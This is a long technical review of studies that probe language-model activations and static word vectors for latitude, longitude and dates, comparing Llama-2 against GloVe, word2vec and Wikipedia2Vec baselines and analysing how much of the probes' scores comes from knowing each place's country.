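Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all six lists, leaving out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time. They scored it by proximity error, because an error of 500 km matters much more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. The proximity error for Lyon, for example, is the fraction of places whose predicted positions are closer to Lyon's true position than Lyon's own predicted position is. A perfect prediction scores 0, and random predictions average 0.5.

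The table gives the average proximity errors for the 70B model. The last two columns are from a separate test that left out whole types of entry, such as natural landmarks or books.

| List | Block left out | Block in fitting | Block left out of fitting | Type in fitting | Type left out of fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
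| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Artworks | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Leaving out a country more than doubled the error on the world list, to 0.164, which is still much better than chance. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, the left-out countries were mostly in the correct direction from the average of the fitting data, but in the wrong absolute position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates for places, and that the probe has to memorise how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

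The result rules out a model whose only geographic information is a separate, unrelated switch for each country, because the probe would then place all left-out countries at the same spot. But country and region switches together would also produce the right direction and the wrong distance, as they did for France. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that a hierarchy of such features could explain their results.

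Chance is also an easy baseline to beat. On a timeline with evenly spaced entries, a probe that put every left-out item in the middle would score 0.375, because items near the middle would be almost right. The New York score of 0.433 for left-out boroughs is therefore poor, and gives little reason to think that Llama-2 has a map of the city.

Leaving a century out of the fitting data barely changed the probe's error for historical figures, but the data still included people who died just before and just after that century. Someone who died in 1805 has a lot in common with people who died in 1795, so the probe only had to interpolate between nearby dates.

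Barenholtz tried much larger gaps with Llama-2-7B. He divided the historical figures into five equal blocks by year of death and left out one block at a time, and R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19. When he left out each of five continents in turn, R² for the places fell below zero. This is a harsh test, because if the model's arrangement of places is curved, a linear probe fitted on four continents could predict locations on the fifth very poorly even if the model has a decent map. Still, the result means that nobody has shown a latitude direction in Llama-2 that works the same way everywhere.

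Barenholtz also measured how well the ordinary probe ordered places within the same country. With each country's average subtracted, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Within centuries, the correlation for year of death was only 0.12. Replacing every prediction with the average prediction for the place's country raised R², from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude, so most of the probe's original score comes from putting places in the right country.

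The activations may still contain finer information. Since nearly all the variation in latitude is between countries, the fitting mostly chooses weights that separate them. When Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a country label could linearly predict, and fitted a new probe to what was left, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Country switches alone can't explain this, but features for states and provinces might, especially since many of the names include a state or province. For year of death, the same procedure gave a correlation of only 0.13, so there is much less evidence of a timeline finer than centuries.

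### Types of entry and principal components

A latitude probe could also be combining several unrelated features, such as one for the latitude of cities and another for the latitude of lakes. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole types of entry, except the largest on each list, out of the probe's training data. The error on the left-out types rose moderately for places and not at all for historical figures. It rose most for artworks, from 0.159 to 0.271, but the probe still predicted their order of release well. Films, songs and books are spread differently over the decades, so the predicted dates for the left-out type were probably off by a fairly constant amount.

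This is decent evidence that the model uses much the same features for different kinds of places. But it doesn't address the worry about countries, because a feature that only indicates whether a place is in France would be active for a French lake as well as a French town.

They also tested the probe with fewer weights by replacing the full activations with the few principal components that vary most. R² rose gradually as they added components, but the rank correlation, which depends only on whether the places are in the right order, rose much faster. They concluded that the model's spatial features must be prominent enough to appear among the top dozen components, and that the probe needs the extra weights to convert the order into exact coordinates. The first few components mostly separated the types of entry.

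Barenholtz's probe of Llama-2-7B scored 0.86 for latitude with 300 components, compared with 0.88 using all 4,096 numbers, so memorisation by a large probe explains very little of the result. The top components could still be about countries, though. Barenholtz found that country labels linearly account for a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the activations for places, which is easily enough to dominate those components.

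### Regional features in the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark guessed that the model represents places using a mesh with several levels of detail, in which each place is a combination of its nearest reference points at each level. On this view, regional features can together serve as a map, because enough overlapping regions can locate a place quite precisely.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for the model's own features on the same data. An ordinary probe has to predict latitude, whether or not latitude is what the activations express most clearly. Modell's method instead searches for whichever function f of a place's location z the activations x predict best. It minimises

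Σ (f(z) − w·x − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂J(f)

where the sum runs over all the places, w and b are the weights and baseline of a linear probe, and J(f) is large for functions that change abruptly from place to place. To stop the method from choosing a constant, which would be trivially easy to predict, f must have a mean of zero and a variance of one. After finding the best function, the method looks for the next best that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.

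Modell applied this to 17,381 American places and 29,503 artworks, using activations from the middle of Llama-2-7B. Some of the resulting functions were easier to predict than latitude, longitude or release date. Three of the functions for places were much easier to predict than the rest. Together, the functions trace a curved sheet for places and a curved line for dates, both of which bend through many dimensions of the activations.

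To make 32 of the functions for places easier to interpret, Modell rotated them so that each would be close to zero over most of the map. Many of the rotated functions were then concentrated on individual states, and the equivalent functions for artworks were concentrated on decades. This is partly due to the method, because such a rotation tends to turn any large set of smooth functions into local patches. But the method doesn't favour state borders, so the match with states suggests that the activations do separate many of them. This is consistent with the mesh, but also with a model that mostly represents which state a place is in. The smooth functions can't show how much the model represents about position within a state, because the penalty on abrupt changes blurs the borders anyway.

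### Cities in the Atlantic and the missing date line

Soon after the paper appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *muddles about models* that its world map puts dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean, which nobody with a real map in mind would do. This is probably because a linear probe averages when the activation is ambiguous. If a name suggests Britain and the United States equally, the average of the two countries' positions is in the sea off Newfoundland. The misplaced cities are therefore evidence of uncertainty, and perhaps of country features, but a model could have a good map and still be unsure where an obscure town belongs on it.

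Marcus also quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who asked whether the model would use these positions to work out the distance between two cities. Davis was willing to bet that it would not, but only interventions on the model can show whether he was right.

Davis also objected that the probe treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, although the two ends meet. Suva, the capital of Fiji, is at about 178 degrees east, and Apia, the capital of Samoa, is at about 172 degrees west. They are roughly 1,150 km apart, but the probe's scale puts them 350 degrees apart, out of a maximum of 360.

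This is a fair criticism of the probe, but Gurnee and Tegmark chose the scale, not Llama-2. The same activations might support a different probe that does join the ends. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried this by replacing latitude φ and longitude θ with a position in three-dimensional space:

x = cos φ cos θ, y = cos φ sin θ, z = sin φ

Suva and Apia are close together in these coordinates, as they are on a globe. A linear probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model, predicted the three coordinates with an average error of 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. *More than Correlation* (2023) had already addressed the issue by training probes for the smaller models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo to minimise geographic distance. Those probes also had low errors on held-out places.

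So the flat longitude scale was not a limit on what the activations contain. But the globe probe doesn't show that the model has a globe, because a set of country switches would also pass this test, with three weights per country instead of two. The selection of places adds to this concern. jacob_drori removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places after the model failed to name their country correctly, so the model could evidently identify the country of every remaining place.

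Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tested the date line in a commercial text-embedding model. Such models turn a whole text into one list of numbers, mainly for use in search engines, and customers see only that list. The researchers made an axis from a few pairs of extreme examples instead of fitting a probe. For latitude, one can subtract the vector for Cape Horn from the vector for the seed vault on Svalbard and see how closely other places' vectors point in the resulting direction.

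With only two pairs per axis, scores from Google's text-embedding-004 correlated with true latitude at 0.80 and with true longitude at 0.94. The Statue of Liberty's score was far off, possibly because the statue has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words. A second test split the world's large cities into three stretches. Scores correlated with the cities' west-to-east order at 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.70 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.93 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan.

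Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle. However, the last stretch of longitude is probably the easiest, since most of its cities fall into two groups, one in Asia and Oceania and the other in the Americas, separated by the Pacific. Telling the two groups apart would alone give a high correlation. A single loop that puts all the cities in order would be better evidence, and the researchers were still working on a circular version of the method.

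### Does accuracy keep rising with size?

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) fitted probes on the same world list to many more model families, including GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Pythia. Even very small models gave rough but recognisable world maps, and R² rose consistently with size in every kind of model. Size wasn't the only factor, since the largest BERT, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model with a billion. XLM-R, which was trained on many languages, did worse than similar models trained mainly on English.

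Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more inputs to fit. To rule this out as the reason for their higher scores, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores got slightly worse. This is a weak test because a copy gives a linear probe no new information. Barenholtz made a better comparison by reducing the activations of Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B to 300 components each. Llama-2 still led by 0.86 to 0.74 on latitude, almost the same gap as with the full activations, so its advantage came from what the activations contained rather than their length.

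Errors fell on every continent as the Pythia models got larger, but the differences between countries increased relative to the average error. Probes did somewhat better on places in countries that the training text mentioned often, but a place's population made no difference.

The pattern is less clear in the most recent survey. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) fitted coordinate probes to 17 open models from five families, including Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025. The models had 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. R² was between 0.43 and 0.68 in every model, and near zero when the researchers shuffled the coordinates.

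| Model | Parameters (billions) | R², latitude | R², longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 27 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The scores are lower than those for Llama-2 and don't rise with model size, but the test was too limited to show whether newer models place cities more or less precisely, or whether size still matters. Wu and colleagues used only 45 cities, so each probe had 36 to learn from, compared with about 32,000 in the Llama-2 experiment. With so few examples, the probe is probably the weakest part of the measurement. Well-known cities are also a poor test of the effect of size, because even a small model has processed a great deal of text about them. The survey does show that the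 basic finding isn't peculiar to Llama-2.

### Finer detail in newer models

The weak New York scores left open whether better models would have better maps of single cities. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) is one of the few studies to look inside a city with current open models. It trained versions of GPT-OSS, Qwen and Gemma to write descriptions of locations in cities such as Los Angeles, and fitted small neural networks to predict coordinates from their activations. The predictions had lower errors for every trained version than for its original.

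The results depended heavily on how the training supplied the location. One version of GPT-OSS was trained with the exact latitude and longitude written next to each description. When the researchers grouped its activations and plotted the groups on a map, they found no coherent regions. Versions that received the location as a learned vector did form continuous regions. Putting coordinates next to text evidently isn't enough to organise a model's activations geographically, at least with this amount of training.

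Dates have a similar limit. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) fitted time probes to Llama and Gemma models. The probes recovered the broad order of events, but within five-year periods the correlation between predicted and true order was below 0.3. Barenholtz also found a low correlation within centuries, although obscure deaths in the Middle Ages are a harder test than datable modern events.

Feuerstein and colleagues had more success with dates, but they used whole documents instead of names. They ordered the State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 along an axis made from the earliest and latest speeches. They scored the ordering with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With an axis made from three pairs of early and late speeches, an embedding model from Voyage AI scored 0.79, meaning it put about nine in ten pairs in the right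 order. OpenAI's older ada-002 model scored 0.59.

Feuerstein and colleagues also tried daily news from May 2020 to October 2025. An axis made from articles at both ends of a period ordered the days in between well, but it failed on days before or after the period. They concluded that the axis follows the changing subjects of the news rather than a general scale of time. For example, an axis that runs from the pandemic to a later war would not necessarily put the following year's events further along. Similarly, when Barenholtz left out large blocks of years, filling a gap was much easier than going beyond the end.

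### Coordinates from photographs

A last group of studies tests whether training on text matters when the input isn't text. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues showed photographs to models and fitted ridge probes to predict where each was taken. They used 5,000 landmark photographs and samples of everyday pictures from Flickr, with at most five from any one area, so that Paris and New York would not dominate.

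Models trained on both images and text reached an R² of up to 0.8 on landmarks and street scenes. Across all kinds of pictures, the larger ones averaged above 0.4, while models trained only on images mostly averaged below 0.3. In the clearest comparison, MetaCLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, beat an image-only model more than ten times its size that was trained on the same images. The models trained with text also located pictures of signs and writing fairly easily, but the image-only models did not.

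Captions often name the place in the picture, so it isn't surprising that they help. Locatelli and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised captioned photographs by leaving out photographs whose captions mentioned coordinates or countries. The scores hardly changed. A model might still recognise the Trevi Fountain and then use what it has learned about Rome from text.

Prompts mattered much more here than they did for place names in Llama-2. Without a question, the location became harder to recover in the later layers of Google's Gemma 3, until R² fell below zero. When the researchers asked the models to guess the latitude and longitude, the decline in Gemma was much smaller, and the score for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on landmarks rose to 0.88. Many questions about a photograph have nothing to do with where it was taken, so a model may carry the location forward only when the text requires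 it.

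## The same test on fixed word vectors

An R² of 0.88 for Llama-2 is hard to interpret without the same probe's score on a much simpler representation. Barenholtz made that comparison for two of Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, the world places and the historical figures. He kept the names, the train-test split and the ridge probe, but replaced the activations with static word vectors.

He tried averaged word vectors, which contain only the associations of the words in a name, and static entity vectors, which contain the associations of one particular place or person. Llama-2's activations differ from both because its layers process the name as a whole and because it was trained on far more text. Comparing the three shows roughly how much of the score can come from word associations, how much comes from identifying the right place, and how much only the language model adds.

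### Averaged word vectors

The word vectors came from GloVe, word2vec and fastText. According to Stanford NLP, GloVe training starts from a table of how often each pair of words occurs together, then adjusts the vectors to make their dot products match the logarithms of the co-occurrence probabilities. The GloVe vectors in this comparison were trained on six billion tokens of Wikipedia and news text.

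For a name such as Lake Victoria, averaging combines the vector for "lake" with a vector for "Victoria" that also reflects a queen, an Australian state and a Canadian city. Between 85% and 92% of the place names, and nearly all the historical figures, had at least one word with a vector. The table gives R² on held-out items.

| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Both coordinates | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
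| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| word2vec | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | – | – | 0.88 | 0.79 |

So vectors that ignore even the order of the words in a name account for half or more of the variation in location and about half of the variation in year of death. Llama-2 still does much better, with an R² 0.28 to 0.41 higher on the items that GloVe covers. Barenholtz resampled whole countries and centuries to check that this lead didn't depend on just a few of them.

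Llama-2 may do better because most names take several tokens, which its layers can combine. To test this, he averaged Llama-2's starting vectors for all the tokens in each name, before the first layer. R² was 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as for the static word vectors. Most of Llama-2's lead therefore comes from how its layers process the tokens, rather than from having all the tokens in the name.

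### Which words track longitude

Even an average of word vectors contains some information about longitude. Barenholtz took 15,923 common words, measured how similar each word's GloVe vector was to that of every place name, and correlated these similarities with the places' coordinates. He excluded a list of country names and geographic terms but missed a few, such as "madagascar".

Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred", while names of places further west were closer to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim". This makes sense because Americans write much of the text about American places, while English text about Europe, India or Australia often uses British spelling. Spelling can therefore help separate the Americas from most of the rest of the world, even if the text never says where any place is.

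The pattern for latitude was less clear. Southern places were closer to words such as "mozambican", "australians" and "dengue", but northern places were closer to a mixture that included "theorem", "transcript" and "xerox", which he didn't try to interpret. The strongest correlations for single words were about 0.45. These are the most extreme of thousands, so they show what kind of cue is available but not which cues the probe uses.

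In a second test that came closer to that question, Barenholtz removed the directions associated with a category of words from every name's vector and refitted the probe. Removing the directions for 68 country names lowered R² for latitude by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for random sets of similar words. Climate words also mattered slightly for latitude. Compass words mattered no more than random words, even though Gatti and colleagues had recovered a weak signal for north from them. None of these removals lowered R² for latitude far below its starting value of 0.47, because the information is spread over many weak associations.

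### One vector for each place or person

Some of Llama-2's lead could come from working out what a name refers to, which an average of word vectors can't do. Entity vectors avoid this problem. *Wikipedia2Vec* (Yamada, Asai and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that learns a vector for every Wikipedia article alongside ordinary word vectors. It trains them together to predict the words near each word, the words around each link to an article, and the other articles that an article shares a link with. Wikipedia's editors usually link only the first mention of a subject on a page, so the tool adds links to later mentions. It ignores tables and infoboxes, which matters here because Wikipedia usually puts coordinates there.

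The next table covers only the 5,984 held-out places and 4,707 held-out people with an entity vector.

| Vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
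| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The second and third rows use the same text and tool, so the rise from 0.61 to 0.79 for latitude comes from giving each place its own vector. For year of death, the entity vectors do as well as Llama-2, within the margin of error. For places, they match Pythia but score about 0.11 lower than Llama-2.

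The entity vectors compare less well when error is measured in kilometres. Their R² implies errors about 1.4 times as large as Llama-2's, because √(0.21/0.105) is about 1.4, but their median error is more than three times as large. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so probably Llama-2 is usually fairly close but sometimes puts a place on the wrong continent, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong almost everywhere. Pythia has the same R² as the entity vectors but half their median error, presumably for the same reason. Barenholtz's own maps also show the entity vectors producing a blurred version of the layout. Calling the entity vectors equal to Pythia on places is misleading without mentioning the difference in median error.

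The entity vectors also have two advantages over Llama-2. First, the researcher picks the vector for the right article, while Llama-2 gets only the name and has to infer, for example, which Victoria is meant. Second, the vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the lists. An article about a town normally links to its county and country, so learning to predict links is close to learning a country label. Wikipedia's articles on individual years list notable people who died in them, so some vectors may reflect a link to the year that the probe has to predict.

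Links affect these vectors. When Yamada and colleagues trained them without the link graph, their correlation with human judgements of how closely entities are related fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Yamada and colleagues also published vectors trained without the graph, and a probe on those would show how much links contribute to the scores of 0.79 and 0.80.

A smaller concern is that only 89% of the places and 63% of the people had entity vectors, and every method did worse on the rest. Llama-2's R² for latitude was 0.89 on places with an entity vector and 0.70 on places without one. The drop was similar for the word vectors, so the ranking is probably sound, but the scores in the table are somewhat inflated for every method.

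Barenholtz presents the entity vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's score once someone supplies the right identity. That seems right, and it is a serious problem for treating a high R² as evidence of a world model, but it doesn't show that Llama-2 gets its score in the same way.

### What knowing the country is worth

An example with nine cities in three countries shows why R² can be so high without a detailed map. The latitudes are real, rounded to the nearest degree, and the prediction for each city is its country's average.

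| City | True latitude | Country average | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 48 | 36 | 144 |
| Los Angeles | 34 | 36 | 4 |
| Miami | 26 | 36 | 100 |
| Kitale, Kenya | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Nairobi | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Malindi, Kenya | −3 | −1 | 4 |
| Stavanger | 59 | 64 | 25 |
| Trondheim | 63 | 64 | 1 |
| Tromsø | 70 | 64 | 36 |

The average of all nine is 33 degrees, and the squared distances from it add up to 6,696. That total always splits into two parts:

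Σ(y − ȳ)² = Σ n_g(ȳ_g − ȳ)² + Σ(y − ȳ_g)²

Here y is a city's latitude, ȳ is the overall average, ȳ_g is the average for the city's country, and n_g is the number of cities in that country. The first term on the right, 6,378, measures how far apart the country averages are. The second, 318, measures the spread of cities within their countries. Predicting each city's latitude as its country's average leaves only the second term unexplained, so R² is 1 − 318/6,696, or 0.95, even though this prediction puts Seattle and Miami at the same latitude.

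Suppose a different probe gets the layout within every country exactly right but places each whole country ten degrees too far north or south. Its squared errors add up to 900 and its R² is 0.87. That is lower than the R² of the previous probe, which has no layout within any country.

In the real list, too, differences between countries make up 96% of the variation in latitude and 97% of the variation in longitude, so guessing each place's country average gives an R² of about 0.96. A probe could therefore get nearly all of the possible score without any information about where a place is within its country. The model would still have to identify the country, and Llama-2 scores lower than 0.96.

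Word associations also reveal a place's country fairly well. In word2vec vectors, Liétard and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between cities in the same country, compared with 0.24 for cities in different countries.

Differences between centuries account for an even larger share of the variation in dates. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, while the standard deviation of the whole list is roughly 450 years, so the variance within centuries is about (29/450)², or 0.4% of the total. Even sorting people into just three eras, divided at the years 500 and 1400, would give an R² of 0.80. GloVe's R² of 0.50 is well below that, so its vectors don't reliably place people in the right era.

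### Order within countries and centuries

Within countries, the probe on Llama-2 ordered places only weakly, and the static vectors did worse. Llama-2 did much better within whole continents, with a correlation of 0.80 for latitude, compared with 0.33 for GloVe. But country averages alone reach 0.92 on that test, so most of this order could come from knowing the country.

The low correlations within countries and centuries look damning, but some of this is arithmetic. Places in the same country often lie close together, so even a real map with some blur would put many of them in the wrong order. If a probe's errors have the same spread everywhere and take no notice of borders, the correlation within groups should be about

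r = √[ R²w / (R²w + 1 − R²) ]

where w is the share of the variation that lies within groups. That share is 0.04 for latitude, 0.03 for longitude and 0.004 for year of death. The next table compares the result of this formula with the correlations that Barenholtz measured.

| Vectors | Quantity | R² | Expected r within groups | Measured r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Latitude | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
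| GloVe | Longitude | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| GloVe | Year of death | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Latitude | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Longitude | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Year of death | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | Latitude | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Llama-2-7B | Longitude | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Llama-2-7B | Year of death | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

For year of death, the measured correlations are almost exactly what a timeline with a typical error of about a century would produce. The poor order within centuries follows from that error, so it isn't evidence that the model sorts people into centuries instead of placing them along a line.

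For places, every measured correlation is clearly lower than expected. The expected values are only a guide, because real errors aren't the same size everywhere. But the shortfall appears in both coordinates and all three rows of vectors, so the world probe seems to depend on country membership more than a blurred map would.

This is true of the world probe, but not necessarily of the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark's separate probe for American places had an R² of 0.80 with the same 7B model, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89 within a single country. That probe did not have to tell countries apart, so all of its weights could fit differences within the United States. It also benefited from the many entries that include the name of a state. Nobody has yet tested static vectors on the American list, where the state names would help them too. That would be a better test than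 the world list, because all the places are in the same country and country membership could not help predict their locations.

### Removing countries from the activations

Barenholtz also removed information from the language models' activations and fitted new probes to what was left. He first removed what static word vectors could predict, by fitting a linear map from the names' static vectors to their activations and subtracting its predictions. For Llama-2-7B, this removed a third or less of the variation in the activations, but R² for the coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the static vectors. R² for year of death fell from 0.78 to about 0.3. Removing random directions with the same amount of variation, or using static vectors that belonged to other names, made almost no difference.

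So the probe depends most on the part of the activations that overlaps with word associations. The same would be true of a model with a perfect map, because static vectors predict about half of the variation in latitude, and subtracting their prediction would remove that half from the map.

Next he subtracted what country or century labels could predict, as described earlier. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. For the last two rows, he also removed either the static word vectors' remaining contribution or, for comparison, random directions with the same amount of variation.

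| Removed from the activations | R², latitude | r within countries, latitude | r within countries, longitude | r within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Country or century | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Country or century, and static vectors | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Country or century, and random directions | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Removing country labels reduces R² to 0.01 or less for both map coordinates, and removing century labels does the same for year of death. This doesn't show that the model had only country labels to begin with. The subtraction leaves each place's position relative to its country's average, which makes up 4% of the variation in latitude, so even a perfect map would then score only about 0.04.

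The correlation of 0.55 within countries is more informative, since country labels alone would give zero. It is consistent with the tiny R², because 0.55² × 0.04 is about 0.01. The world probe captured little of this finer information.

Word vectors explain some of the correlation, but not most of it. Removing their remaining contribution lowered it from 0.55 to 0.46 for latitude and from 0.53 to 0.39 for longitude, whereas random removals barely changed it. The rest could come from a map, from features for states and provinces, or from richer associations than an average of word vectors can hold. For historical figures, word vectors accounted for nearly all of the weak ordering within centuries.

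When Barenholtz added the static vectors to Llama-2's full activations instead, R² rose by at most 0.01. The activations apparently already contain whatever a linear probe could get from the static vectors.

All of these removals took place in saved copies of the activations, after the model had finished running, so they don't show whether Llama-2 uses any of this information.

### Leaving out continents and periods

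Barenholtz also ran his harsher test on the static vectors. This test leaves out one of five continents, or one of five blocks of death years, at a time. The table gives R² computed over all the left-out predictions together.

| Quantity | GloVe | word2vec | Entity vectors | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | −0.52 | −0.40 | −0.03 | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| Longitude | −0.89 | −0.94 | −0.68 | −0.74 | −0.64 |
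| Year of death | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.27 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Every kind of vector failed on the continents. The negative scores are less bad than they look, because a probe with no information would also score below zero. It would guess the average position of the other four continents, which is wrong for the fifth. Using rough central positions for the continents, that guess would score about −0.3 for latitude and −0.7 for longitude. Most of the results are close to those values or worse. Llama-2 is slightly better on latitude, and the entity vectors are clearly better.

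The longitude scale makes the test harder than necessary. Llama-2's median error in longitude was 17 degrees for Africa and 24 for Europe, but 152 for the Americas and 148 for Oceania. The Americas and Oceania lie at opposite ends of the flat scale, although they face each other across the Pacific. Repeating the test with the globe coordinates that jacob_drori used would remove these artificial ends. The test might still fail, since latitude has no such problem and Llama-2's median latitude error for Europe was 34 degrees.

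Results were better for the periods. Guessing the average of the other four blocks would score somewhere near −0.5. All five kinds of vector beat that, but only the language models scored above zero. The median errors in years show that they succeeded mostly in the middle of the timeline.

| Period left out | GloVe | word2vec | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 644 | 647 | 538 | 509 |
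| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 204 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 138 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 210 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 413 | 328 | 337 |

The block from 1386 to 1599 is a weak test because the average of the other periods falls close to it. The block from 1600 to 1814 is a much better test, because guessing the average would miss by more than 300 years. Llama-2's median error there was 97 years, about the same as the 101 years under a random split. It had no examples from those two centuries, yet it placed people roughly correctly between the earlier and later ones. Separate, unrelated features for each century could not produce this result, but features that overlap several centuries could. Vocabulary that changes gradually could too, and this is probably why GloVe also did better than guessing.

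The errors were several times larger at the two ends of the timeline, where the probe had to predict dates outside the range it was fitted on.

### Larger models and harder items

Llama-2-7B was the largest model in this comparison. The 70B version has a higher R² on both lists, and it might capture more detail within countries or do better on a held-out continent. There is no strong reason to assume it would behave like the 7B model, and comparing it with the static vectors would be easy.

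Newer models, from 2025, give some indirect evidence through their answers, not their activations. *GPSBench* (2026) tested how well 14 models could match coordinates to places. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about the country 96.5% of the time, the province 72.9% and the city 23.0%. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 81.1%, 61.2% and 12.9%, and for the much smaller Qwen3-8B they were 59.4%, 26.4% and 1.0%. The models clearly had geographic knowledge finer than countries, but even the best were much less accurate on cities than on countries, partly because there are many more cities to choose from.

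Barenholtz proposes testing items whose location or date differs from what their names and surrounding words would suggest. Moscow, Idaho, is an example. Averaging word vectors would pull its predicted location towards Russia, and a language model given only the name might make the same mistake. But if earlier text made clear that the town was in Idaho, the model's activation for "Moscow" could change, while a static word vector would stay the same.

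## Why text statistics make coordinates decodable

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why dates and coordinates can be decoded from counts of neighbouring words, which contain neither. The researchers assume that the closer two years or two places are, the more often writers mention them together. They prove that word vectors trained on such text have components shaped like waves over time or space. A linear probe can approximate a date or a coordinate by taking a weighted sum of these components.

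### From counts to word vectors

Common words appear near almost everything, so a raw count reveals little until it is compared with chance. Recchia and Louwerse made this comparison with pointwise mutual information, and Karkada and colleagues use a close relative. For words i and j with frequencies Pᵢ and Pⱼ, which appear together with frequency Pᵢⱼ, the normalised co-occurrence is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

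The numerator of M is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the average of the actual and chance frequencies. If two cities appear together twice as often as chance predicts, M is 0.67 and the pointwise mutual information is 0.69, using natural logarithms. The two measures differ more for extreme pairs, such as words that never appear together, for which pointwise mutual information is minus infinity and M is −2. M always lies between −2 and 2, so a few rare pairs can't dominate the fit.

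Word2vec adjusts its vectors until words that often appear together have high dot products. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close approximation of this training exactly. In effect, it looks for the vectors w that minimise

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of words. A vocabulary of 25,000 words has 625 million pairs, and vectors with a few hundred numbers each can't match them all. The best they can do is to reproduce the strongest patterns in M. A pattern here is an eigenvector, a list v with one number per word that keeps its shape when multiplied by M, so that Mv = λv. The eigenvalue λ measures how strong the pattern is. After training, the first number in each word's vector is that word's entry in the strongest pattern times √λ, the second number comes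 from the next strongest pattern, and so on. Latent semantic analysis made a similar cut when Louwerse and Zwaan kept the 300 strongest patterns in their newspapers.

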